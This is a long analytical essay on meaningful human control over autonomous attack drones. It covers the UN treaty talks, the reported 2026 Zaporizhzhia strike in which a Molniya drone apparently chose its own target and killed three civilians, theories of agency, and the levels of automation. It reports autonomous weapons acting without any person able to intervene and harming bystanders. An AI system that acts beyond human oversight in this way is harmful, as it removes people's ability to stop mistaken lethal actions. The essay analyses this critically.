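# Meaningful human control over autonomous drones and the design of human agency

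## Autonomous drones and the people who decide a strike

A drone is an aircraft that flies without a crew on board. Armed forces use drones to watch the ground, to carry bombs and missiles, and increasingly as weapons themselves. A one-way attack drone carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it strikes. For most of the history of armed drones, people have flown them by remote control. The pilot sits at a control station, which may be a few kilometres from the target or on another continent. The pilot watches the drone's camera feed over a radio or satellite link, steers, and gives the command to attack.

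An autonomous drone does some of this work without human input, though how much varies. An autopilot that holds a course and a function that flies the drone home when its link fails are both autonomous in a small way, but neither affects what the drone attacks. The dispute is mostly about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without a person intervening in those tasks. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva, uses nearly the same words. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the group provisionally agreed to characterise such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

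That description leaves much open, and on 4 September 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, clarified two points. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that a drone that can select its own targets meets the description, whatever purpose its makers had in mind. He also said that a system still counts as autonomous if people give it a category of target and it works out which objects in that category to attack. He distinguished this from cases where the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

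People make decisions about an autonomous drone too, but earlier and in more general terms than a remote pilot does. Whether those decisions amount to what diplomats and philosophers call "meaningful human control" depends on which parts of a strike people decide.

### The steps of a strike

Armed forces divide an attack into steps in various ways, but six steps are enough to show where decisions can be made. Saying that a machine "decides" a step means only that no person decides it at the time. The result depends on software that people wrote earlier and on what the sensors register.

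The first step is defining the mission. A commander, the person who decides that a drone is used at all, sets the place, the time and the kind of target. Legislators, meaning here both national lawmakers and the states that agree treaties, have already limited what the commander may order. Designers have also limited which orders the drone can carry out. It cannot follow an instruction to spare ambulances, for example, if it has no way to tell an ambulance from a lorry.

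The next step is searching. An operator, the person who launches a drone or supervises or approves its actions during a mission, can search by turning the camera and studying the picture. Software can also search, within borders drawn by the commander or operator. Anyone who relies on its reports will not consider an object it passed over. Even so, searching seems the most harmless step to hand over to a machine, and few people worry about surveillance drones that search by themselves and report to a person.

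Identifying means working out what a thing is. An operator interprets the picture using background knowledge, such as that farmers move machinery in July or that the unit on the left reported friendly vehicles an hour ago. Software compares sensor data with patterns learned from training examples, or with a target profile, which is a general description such as a vehicle type. The designer who chose the examples has therefore determined much of how the software will identify things long before the flight.

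Selecting a target is different from identifying one, though people often confuse the two. An operator may correctly identify eight military trucks and attack one of them, or none. The operator and the machine can share the decision about which to attack. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the London defence institute, says that operators of the British-supplied Brimstone missile assign it an area on the map, and the missile finds and attacks tanks or other vehicles inside it. The operators choose the area and the kind of target but leave the choice of individual vehicles to the missile.

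Engaging a target means attacking it, and the moments before impact are the last chance to call off the attack. Many drones in Ukraine already automate this step. The operator selects a target on the screen, then the drone locks on and flies the final stretch alone. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian news site's summary of a New York Times investigation, this was until recently the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war.

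Last, someone has to assess what the weapon hit, who was there, and whether to strike again. A pilot may see part of this through the camera or a second drone overhead. A one-way drone with no radio link sends nothing back, so the people who launched it must learn the outcome from some other source or launch the next one without knowing.

Legislators play a small part for now. The Geneva group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch listed among the agreed elements a requirement of control and human judgement sufficient to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Russia's delegate agreed that human control matters and added that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Turkey had said on 4 September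 that it does not read the wording as demanding constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Austria wanted the agreed elements to become the basis for negotiating a binding protocol, but the November conference ended with "no firm commitment", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 because Russia blocked formal negotiations.

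The existing law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, still applies to every weapon. Three of its principles matter most for a drone strike. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack require them to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target, choosing means that reduce the harm, and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

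These duties do not all apply at the same step. Distinction seems to be a matter of identifying targets, which software could conceivably do well for some objects. Proportionality is harder to place because the military advantage of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on what the commander plans to do next week, which a drone's camera cannot detect. The duty to cancel a strike presupposes that a person or system can still cancel it.

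### Why armed forces hand steps to the machine

Jamming is the main reason for making drones autonomous. An enemy can block a remotely piloted drone's link with radio noise, so that the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. A drone that doesn't need the link can't be stopped this way. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, judged that dense air defences and electronic warfare had for three years kept both sides in Ukraine from using either crewed aircraft or drones for battlefield air interdiction, which means strikes on the supplies and reserves behind the front.

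But this argument supports less autonomy than it first seems to. If jamming breaks the link only near the target, the machine needs to take over only after the operator has chosen the target, as the lock-on drones do. There is a case for letting the machine also select the target when the link fails before the target comes into view. Even then, there are alternatives, such as the fibre-optic cable that some drones in Ukraine trail. Jammers cannot affect the cable, and it keeps the pilot in charge, though it adds weight and shortens the drone's range.

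Speed is the second reason. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, and it keeps moving during the delay on the link and the time the pilot takes to react. Software reacts faster. But in a joint statement that appears in Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, argue that the "sheer speed and scale" of military AI is one of the things that keep armies from respecting distinction, proportionality and precautions. They are discussing language models that propose and rank targets, but the concern also applies to any step that a machine completes before a person could object.

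Remote piloting ties up at least one trained person per drone for the length of the flight. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, claimed in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 drones of a single Russian type, the Molniya, every month, or a thousand a day, not counting those that get through. Ukraine turned to drones early in the war because Russia had more soldiers, according to War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College. The journal attributes roughly 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in the war to drones. Piloting near the front is also dangerous, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a Ukrainian shift towards systems that assist or try to replace human operators in the riskiest missions.

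### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. That day, Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, announced that two people had died and nine were injured, including an eight-year-old boy (prm.ua, *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*). The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

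At first this was one drone attack among many. Seven weeks later, on 24 August, the New York Times reported that no person had chosen the drone's final target. The drone, a Molniya, flew in a group of about six. According to Meduza's summary of the findings, Ukrainian investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a specific place, such as a petrol station. They believe preloaded images of the terrain kept it on course, and that on the approach the software was to pick out the object to hit, using earlier training on what such objects look like. In this case the objects were propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

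A person had sent the drone to hit a propane tank at a petrol station in the afternoon. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) also relates that it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there, spraying fragments over the area. On the reported facts, the software did not single out Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii, who died because the drone hit a building on its way to the tank. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. On this account, the software had no part in assessing that, and it is unknown whether anyone on the Russian side made that assessment.

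The Molniyas that the investigators examined carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the six or so drones in the group was transmitting. This is good evidence that no pilot was watching and that no one could have called the attack off. It is weaker evidence that the drones selected their targets, because a drone that simply flew to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The evidence for target selection comes from the software. The small onboard computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts say that its code showed which kinds of target the system had learned to recognise and attack. The Insider reports that Nvidia, the American company that makes the computer, confirmed the model from photographs. Nvidia sells the same module for civilian robots, however, so identifying the model does not establish what the computer was doing on the drone.

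The account is also uncertain because the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war, and Gizmodo notes that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. Ukrainian officials showed the American reporters the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, but the wreckage of the one that killed does not appear in the newspaper's article. It is also unclear whether the software had fixed on a particular tank before the drone hit the wall. The investigators described how drones of this kind are believed to work, and the account of this one's last seconds is partly inferred from that description.

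Claims that the strike was a first also need qualifying. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system killed civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, likewise limits the claim to deaths that Russia inflicted. CNN Brasil presents the strike as the first time equipment run by artificial intelligence had killed anyone, a much broader claim that wreckage in Zaporizhzhia cannot support. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones over the city since May, and Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

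How to classify the strike also depends on what the Russian planners knew and intended. If they knew about the tanks at that station and sent the drone to destroy them, then people had arguably determined a specific group of targets, in In den Bosch's sense, and the machine only found its way to one of them. If they instead supplied a location and left the software to look for anything resembling a propane tank, the machine selected the target. The flight, the wall and the three deaths would be the same in either case, and investigators cannot tell from the debris what the planners knew or intended.

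## Agency as the capacity to act

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a being that has it. On the account of action that most philosophers start from, intention makes something a person's action, so what the planners of the Zaporizhzhia strike intended matters for more than how to classify their weapon. In a much looser sense of the word, everything is an agent, including a drone, because everything affects something else, as frost affects a road.

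As Schlosser explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the narrower account owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, writing in 1957 and 1963. Despite many disagreements, both held that an event is an action only if someone does it intentionally under some description, and that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Suppose someone intentionally turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar she did not know was there. On their view, alerting him is still something she did, because it is the same event as turning on the light. Other philosophers count two actions here, one generating the other, but they agree that she alerted him.

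A reason, in this sense, combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. A commander wants to cut off the enemy's fuel, believes that destroying a certain depot will do that, and orders the strike. Davidson at first thought that an intention was just this combination of desire and belief. Most philosophers of action now treat intentions as distinct states that people form ahead of time and then use to guide their actions. The later view suits drones better, since a commander may decide what a drone will do days in advance and be asleep when it acts.

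If the Ukrainian investigators are right about how someone programmed the Molniya, then that person sent it intentionally and also killed the three victims, though perhaps not intentionally, just as the woman at the light switch alerted the burglar. So the fact that no person chose the final target does not mean that nobody killed them. The software would change this only if it were itself an agent whose own action came between the sending of the drone and the deaths. Whether the person who sent the drone is to blame is a separate question that depends on what they knew and what they should have checked.

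Davidson also held that the person's mental states must cause the movement in the right way. Philosophers have found it very hard to say what the right way is. In Davidson's example, a climber intends to let go of the rope that holds another man, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His intention caused his grip to loosen, but this was not his action. Similarly, an operator could decide to approve a strike, and the thought could make her hand jerk so that her finger lands on the button. The log would show an approval, although on the standard theory she did not act. Such cases must be rare, but they show that a pressed button is only evidence of a decision.

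### Whether a drone is an agent

On the standard account, a drone would need beliefs, desires or intentions to be an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we can rightly ascribe these to anything whose behaviour becomes easier to predict when we do. A soldier who thinks "it wants the lorry" and runs away from the lorry is predicting the drone's behaviour well, so the drone may pass Dennett's test. Most defenders of the standard theory think that an agent must also have internal states that represent its goal and its surroundings, and must be able to combine them in reasoning. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could do this. Software that compares a camera image with a target profile represents something, but nothing in the reports about the Molniya suggests that it could treat the tank as a means to an end or consider whether to hit it.

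Agency may be a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe it as a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to varying extents: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, choosing between them, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. They see no good reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner is an agent in some sense, as long as its limits are kept in view. An attack drone that searches an area for vehicles would presumably also have a low profile, higher on autonomy than on planning or learning. Chai and Railton add that people still mostly set the end goals of current AI systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. A drone whose commander has supplied the area and the type of target is in roughly the same position.

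Other philosophers have looked for the simplest thing that could count as an agent. Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that taking human intentional action as the model makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary kinds of agency. A bacterium that swims towards food has no intentions, yet it seems to be doing something, unlike a grain of sand carried by the current. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde propose three conditions for this minimal agency. The system must mark itself off from its surroundings (individuality), be the source of what it does there (interactional asymmetry), and act according to its own norms (normativity).

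The asymmetry condition can be expressed mathematically. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both, so dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E). These two equations don't identify either side as the agent. The asymmetry arises because, at certain times, the system can also change a condition p of their interaction by an amount that depends on its own state: Δp = H(S). For example, a diver and a man who slips off a cliff fall in the same way under gravity, but only the diver is acting, because she changed the conditions by using her muscles to leave the edge.

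Agency requires all three conditions at once. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease starts in their body, but no norm of theirs governs it, so it is not an action. When a cat warms her kitten, she satisfies the kitten's norm of staying warm, but the kitten is not the one acting. The bacterium meets all three conditions.

A drone does quite well on asymmetry, since it changes the conditions of its own flight each time it banks towards a vehicle, but it does badly on the other criteria. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, robots count as individuals only because their parts are mechanically connected and an observer or designer judges what the whole does to be useful or coherent. A drone that misses its target fails only by its commander's standards. This is clearest with the one-way attack drone, which does its job by blowing itself up, whereas the bacterium's norms come from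 what keeps it alive. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, so a future machine might qualify, but it would have to sustain itself through what it does. They disagree with Chai and Railton about the vacuum cleaner mainly because they differ on whether goals set by others are enough for agency.

Moral agency is more demanding, since a moral agent is subject to moral standards and accountable for its conduct. *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (Verdiesen, 2017) summarises two definitions that could classify a drone differently. John Sullins counts a robot as a moral agent if it is largely autonomous from its programmers and users, is disposed to do good or harm, and fills a social role that carries responsibility for others. On a generous reading, a drone that escorts a supply convoy might qualify. Kenneth Himma requires that an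 agent freely choose its acts after deliberating, and that it understand and apply concepts such as right and wrong. No drone in the reports from Ukraine comes close to meeting this standard. Himma's definition seems better here, because the question is whether anyone could hold the drone accountable, and it makes little sense to reproach something that cannot understand that it did wrong.

Machine autonomy, the extent to which a machine carries out a task without human input, is a separate matter, and a drone can have a great deal of it. The word "autonomy" can be confusing because philosophers also use it for a person's capacity to choose freely how to act. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* discusses how the philosopher Deborah Johnson and her co-author Merel Noorman distinguish the two. They accept that a machine can act for someone without supervision, as a stockbroker can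 for a client. But a traffic light and a police officer directing traffic are not morally interchangeable, even though they perform the same function. Tollon would rather not use the word for machines at all, partly because its moral sense raises the dispute about free will. Diplomats are unlikely to follow him, and the distinction is clear enough if one keeps to it. The Molniya had more machine autonomy than a piloted drone, but that is not evidence about its moral standing.

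### The operator with two seconds

Operators are agents on any of these accounts, but that does not settle whether a particular operator could have stopped a particular strike. The distinction between general and specific ability helps answer that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates it with two equally skilled tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and nothing prevents her from serving. The other is miles from a court and has no racquet. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, because only she is in a position to serve now.

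Suppose an operator supervises a drone that will attack unless she presses a veto button, and her screen shows her the target two seconds before the attack becomes irrevocable. She has years of training and can recognize an ambulance, so she has the general ability to veto a mistaken strike. Whether she also has the specific ability depends on what vetoing is taken to require. She can easily press a button within two seconds, but it may be impossible for her to notice in that time that the vehicle is an ambulance and press the button for that reason.

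The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes a simple ability from an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Anyone who rolls a six had the simple ability to roll it. An operator who vetoed every third strike without looking would stop some unlawful ones, but she would have only a simple ability to stop them.

The operator may be unable to stop the strike even when trying would succeed. On the conditional analysis of ability, she can stop it if she would stop it if she tried, so a working button is enough. Keith Lehrer's counterexample is a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose. The operator's case has the same structure, except that what prevents her from trying is a lack of time to find out that she should.

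Romy Jaster's proposal is more practical. In its simple form, a person has the ability to do something if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to do it. One could test this by staging mistaken attacks, asking operators to stop them, and counting how often they succeed. The definition does not fix what proportion is high enough or which situations are relevant, so commanders and legislators would have to choose both and defend their choices. The choice of situations could change the result, since an operator who does well with one drone and a clear picture may do badly with six drones and a poor picture.

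The distinction between general and specific ability also changes where to look when something goes wrong. Training improves an operator's general ability. Time, information and a working link give her the specific ability, and other people usually decide whether she has them. Randolph Clarke has argued that if something would prevent a person from acting, and its presence is not up to her, then it is not up to her whether she exercises her capacity. In the two-second case, whether the operator exercised her capacity was up to whoever set that time limit.

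### Three objections to agency as a capacity

Some critics think it is wrong to describe people who work with complex technology as having agency within themselves and bringing it to the machine. They raise three objections, and the distinction between general and specific ability answers some better than others.

The critics first argue that the relevant capacities often belong to no one person. An operator with a radar screen can detect an incoming missile, but neither the operator nor the radar can do so alone. Maps, ultrasound scanners and even dice play a similar part in people's thinking. If a decision emerges from a person and a machine together, the critics say, it is a mistake to look for the one person whose decision it was. This would also challenge the idea that one can trace every outcome back to a person.

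But a tennis player cannot serve without a racquet either, and it is still the player who serves. Philosophers already recognise wide abilities, which depend on a person's surroundings as well as her own make-up. Detecting missiles by radar is such an ability, and the operator has it while she has the radar. The objection is stronger when the machine supplies an assessment and not just a picture. Suppose software marks a car as hostile and the operator approves the strike because of that mark. She acts for a reason, and her act is intentional under the description "approving the recommendation", but she may have no opinion on whether the people in the car are fighters. The standard account can describe this case, and it also shows that the case is troubling because nobody may have had a reason for attacking that car in particular.

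The next objection is that machines erode these capacities. People who rely on automated advice tend to stop checking it, which experimenters have studied as automation bias, and people who leave a task to a machine for long enough lose the skill to do it. A rule that requires a person to work alongside the machine and correct it may therefore depend on abilities that the person has lost through that work.

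A defender of the capacity account can reply that much of this is loss of opportunity rather than ability. A glass in a crate full of packing material is still fragile, though it will not break if someone drops the crate. Similarly, an operator whose display distracts her still has her ability and could use it with a better display. This reply does not cover deskilling. An operator who has not identified a vehicle by herself for three years may have lost the general ability, and giving her more time to identify one will not restore it. The capacity account is compatible with this loss, since many philosophers hold that skills last only with practice. But it means that one cannot establish an operator's abilities once, at the end of her training, and assume them from then on.

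The critics regard the last objection as fundamental. An operator who is capable of alertness and sound judgement is also capable of boredom, fear, prejudice and exhaustion, and she brings all of these capacities to the control station. Listing the ones that make her an agent does not establish which will govern what she does at four in the morning.

This is true, but it is consistent with the standard account, because a person can have a capacity without exercising it. Mele makes a related point in reply to philosophers who think that a person is absent from acts whose motives she disowns. He argues that she more plausibly takes part in them, but defectively. An exhausted operator who clicks "approve" forty times in a row is likewise still acting, though badly. The objection does refute a policy of only requiring a human in the loop, because a government that adopts it is relying on capacities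 that the operator's working conditions may never let her use.

### Agency as impact

The critics propose an alternative account, agency as impact, on which anything is an agent if it makes a difference to the beliefs, decisions or activities of those who attribute agency to it. An asteroid that hits a planet outside the Milky Way is not an agent, because it plays no part in anyone's life. An alien hermit who meditates on a remote planet is not an agent either, even if he is very clever. But a die is an agent if someone rolls it to decide where to go. An ultrasound scanner is an agent in the surgery of a doctor who relies on its images, but not in that of a colleague who ignores them and trusts her own judgement.

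Agency of this kind comes in degrees and at several levels. In an air-defence unit, the radar affects what its operator perceives, the radar and operator together affect what the commander believes, and the unit as a whole affects the enemy. Each is an agent at its own level. An agent can have an impact through six channels. Four of them, goal setting, sensation, evaluation and action, belong to the use of a system and correspond fairly well to defining a drone's mission, searching, identifying and engaging. The other two, design and regulation, act less directly, by determining what operators are able and allowed to do.

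If a commander approves every target that a system proposes, the system's evaluation makes more difference to who dies than his approval does. On the impact account, the system then has a higher degree of agency than the commander. People usually rank the channels differently and assume that whoever sets the goal matters most, which is why courts care so much about intent. Even a reader who wouldn't call the system's influence "agency" has good reason to look at how a drone's software classifies objects before looking at who holds the veto.

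Agency as impact belongs to a family of relational theories, which locate agency in connections between things. For the sociologist Bruno Latour, an agent is whatever makes some difference to a state of affairs, and the network comes before the actors in it. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that agency is never purely human or purely technological, because it arises from people and technologies in association. On one interpretation, only the combination of operator and radar acts, and neither is an agent alone. But this combination keeps growing, because the operator and radar are part of a unit, the unit is part of an army, and the army has allies. If only the largest combination acts, a court has nobody to try. Agency as impact avoids this problem by letting the operator, the unit and the army all be agents at once.

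However, the impact test also counts nearly everything else as an agent. The building that the Molniya hit in Zaporizhzhia made a considerable difference to where the fragments flew, so the test counts its wall as an agent.

That would be harmless if the account also explained who should answer for what, but degrees of impact are a poor guide to blame. Suppose a gunner rolls a die to decide which of six houses to shell. The die has more influence than he does over which family is killed, but nobody would blame the die, and most people would blame the gunner more for using it. The same seems true of a commander who approves whatever the software proposes. He may well be more at fault even though he has less impact. Proponents of agency as impact leave it to further research whether those who bear responsibility are a subset of agents or something else. Their treatment of regulation suggests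 that they will need the older account. They note that holding wrongdoers responsible works partly because many people take their legal duties seriously and adjust their decisions, which only a being that can respond to reasons will do.

### How weapons affect the people who control them

The political theorist Elke Schwarz examines weapons that use artificial intelligence to find and propose targets while a person remains somewhere in the chain. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), she argues that such a weapon partly shapes the human agency that is supposed to control it. The operator works among sensors, networks and screens, which influence what she notices, how long she thinks and what she comes to regard as a normal response. Politicians and officials usually treat the weapon as a tool that someone uses well or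 badly, and Schwarz argues that this view overlooks the weapon's effect on its user.

For Schwarz, a moral agent must understand herself as one, know enough to foresee what may happen, and reach her decision by a process that is her own. She sees three pressures on this capacity. The first is that people tend to reason quickly and automatically, rather than slowly and deliberately, when a machine works fast, and quick reasoning smooths over doubt and ignores missing evidence. The second is that the operator may not know how the machine reaches its results. If a human commander she has served under gives a suspicious order, she has some idea of his training and prejudices, and can judge whether to object. She has no such knowledge of a network, which may be relying on something irrelevant, as one that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs relied on the snow in the background. The third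 is lack of time. The US Army's ATLAS programme, for example, aimed to let the crews of ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. Schwarz adds that a recommendation creates urgency just by appearing on the screen, because it prompts the operator to act on it.

Experience could help, because an operator who works with a system for long enough builds up a mental model of how it behaves and where it goes wrong. But the system also needs frequent software updates, and each one may change the behaviour the operator has just learned.

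Schwarz concludes that the conditions for moral agency cannot be ensured with such weapons, though she still thinks meaningful human control is worth defending as a legal concept. Her argument supports a weaker conclusion, because most of the pressures she describes come from people's choices about speed, updates and what the screen shows. Different choices would give operators back opportunities they had lost, though at some military disadvantage. This objection does not answer her suspicion that people who seldom have to weigh a killing for themselves will become worse at doing so, which would be a loss of the general ability to judge. Her suspicion is plausible, given what happens to other skills, but she offers no measurements to support it.

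She does cite one piece of evidence about how soldiers regard these machines. In June 2017 Verdiesen ran an online experiment among military and civilian staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence and received 239 usable responses. Participants read one of three versions of a story. A drone escorts a supply convoy near Mosul, detects a car approaching at high speed with four people and what look like weapons inside, and attacks. It kills all four people in the car and five children playing near the road. In one version the drone was "human operated" and in another "autonomous". The third version also described the autonomous drone as deliberating independently and weighing the pros and cons.

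Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, four statements about whether the drone thought about what to do, set its own goal, acted freely and planned how to achieve its goal. Verdiesen averaged the ratings into an agency score. Military staff gave the plain autonomous drone a higher score than the human-operated one. She had expected them to see any weapon as a tool and so score the autonomous drone no higher, and she rejected that hypothesis. Participants also trusted the human-operated drone more and felt more anxious about the autonomous ones, even though the events in the story were identical. A later paper, *Moral values related to autonomous weapon systems*, reports the same difference in anxiety among a separate sample of civilians.

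The results warrant caution because the survey spread by email from about 40 of Verdiesen's military colleagues, so the sample does not represent the ministry. The plain autonomous version also ended up with 32 more participants than the human-operated one, possibly because people who expected a survey about autonomous weapons quit when the survey presented a piloted drone.

The wording of the statements is a bigger problem. All four contain the word "independently", as in whether the drone "decides independently" to eliminate the vehicle. Someone who believes an autonomous drone is a mindless machine without a pilot could reasonably agree with that more than she would for a piloted drone. The higher score may therefore show only that participants understood the word "autonomous". Schwarz takes the study to confirm that military personnel see autonomous weapons as having a mind and as acting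 on morally relevant decisions, but the ratings do not show that they see the weapons as acting on such decisions. Verdiesen had written a statement about whether the drone consulted moral rules, but she dropped it after the first pilot study, so the Dutch participants never saw it.

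## Levels of autonomy and what they leave out

In debates about armed drones, people usually describe the human role in a strike with one of three phrases about a loop, the cycle of observing, deciding and acting that repeats throughout a mission. A human is in the loop if the machine attacks only on a person's command. A human is on the loop if the machine attacks by itself but a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if nobody can step in once the machine is running.

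Human Rights Watch used these categories in *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the human on the loop supervised it too little to make a difference. By that standard, a weapon whose operator has two seconds to veto a strike could count as fully autonomous.

The phrases are easy to remember and mark a real difference, but "in the loop" only means that someone gives a command. It doesn't specify who found the target, who identified it, or how much the person giving the command can see.

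### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers had drawn finer distinctions decades earlier. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank studied remotely operated underwater machines and proposed ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the later, better-known wording of these levels and adds what each would leave to a drone operator.

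| Level | What the computer does | What is left for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Finding the options, choosing one and carrying it out |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing one and carrying it out |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing from the short list and carrying out the choice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting it or finding another, and carrying it out |
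| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if she approves | Saying yes or no |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless she vetoes it in time | Noticing a mistake and stopping it before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then informs her | Learning what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs her if she asks | Thinking to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs her if it computes that it should | Reading whatever reports arrive |
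| 10 | Acts and ignores her | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for weapons because it changes what happens when a distracted or confused operator does nothing. The strike is prevented at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, even though the button may look the same on both screens.

Above level 6, the levels differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. This information is useful under water, where an operator who learns that a mechanical arm has picked up the wrong object can often make it put the object back. After a drone strike, the operator can use the information only to change the next strike. A one-way drone without a radio cannot report anything, so levels 7 to 10 are the same for its operator.

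The scale also misses a distinction at its lower levels. A computer that offers a short list of targets is at level 3 whether or not it also offers the option of attacking none of them. An operator choosing between three vehicles has more to do than one approving a single proposal, but she may still never ask whether to attack at all.

A larger limitation is that the ten levels mostly describe deciding and acting, although a computer can do a lot of work before anyone decides. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by distinguishing four functions that designers can automate to different degrees.

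The first function is acquiring information. With little automation, the operator points the camera herself. With more, software steers the sensors or highlights parts of the picture, directing where she looks. The second is analysing the information. She may interpret the picture unaided, or receive a label such as "military vehicle" and only have to judge whether to believe it. The third is deciding, which the ten levels describe well. The fourth is acting, where she may fly the drone into the target or only start a sequence that the drone completes.

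These functions correspond fairly well to searching, identifying, selecting and engaging. But a strike also includes defining the mission and assessing the result, and the model has no separate function for either. This omission matters little in air traffic control, one of the model's main applications, because a controller has the same mission every day. A commander's mission changes each time, and when the drone is autonomous, people make most of their decisions while defining it.

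Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to choose how much to automate each function by considering first the effects on the person's workload, awareness and skills, and then the automation's reliability and the consequences of mistakes. A designer who follows this advice could reasonably heavily automate the search for targets and leave the decision to attack to a person.

### Sharkey's levels for weapons

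Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, adapted the older scale to weapons in *Staying in the loop* (2016). He describes five levels of human supervision:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. She has to judge what the target is and whether attacking it is justified.
2. Software provides a list of targets and a person chooses from it. She still has to make both judgements, but only about objects on the list.
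3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack. She has to find out whether anything is wrong with the proposal.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. She has the same job with a deadline, and the attack goes ahead if she misses it.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without involving anyone. Nobody has anything left to do about that target.

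Sharkey considers the first level ideal, would accept the second if the person really does assess each target, and rejects the other three. Rejecting the third is controversial because many people would say that level keeps a human in the loop. He rejects it because of automation bias.

Even so, the second level is not always better than the third. An operator who receives one proposal, a live picture and ten minutes to study it may deliberate more than one who must choose from a new list every thirty seconds. Sharkey could fairly reply that he would not accept the latter case either, because the hurried operator is not really assessing her targets. But then whether the arrangement is acceptable depends on time and information, which a system's level on the scale does not determine.

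### Task, relationship and sophistication

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, thinks people confuse three things when they call one machine more autonomous than another. In *Army of None* (2018), he distinguishes the task the machine performs, the relationship between the human and the machine during that task, and the sophistication of the machine's decision-making. A machine can rank high on one of these and low on another.

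Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz had earlier compared a toaster with a mine to show why the task matters. Both are simple devices that work without a person once someone has set them, but the mine is more dangerous because of what it does.

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe the second dimension, the relationship between human and machine. Scharre applies them to each task separately. A drone can have a human out of the loop for navigation and in the loop for choosing targets on the same flight, so there is no need to pick one term for the whole drone.

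A weapon needs little sophistication to select its own targets. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose location nobody knew at launch (InternetUA, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль*, 2026). It searches for radar emissions, which is easier than telling a lorry from an ambulance in a camera image. A surveillance drone could run far more advanced software and still leave every decision about force to people.

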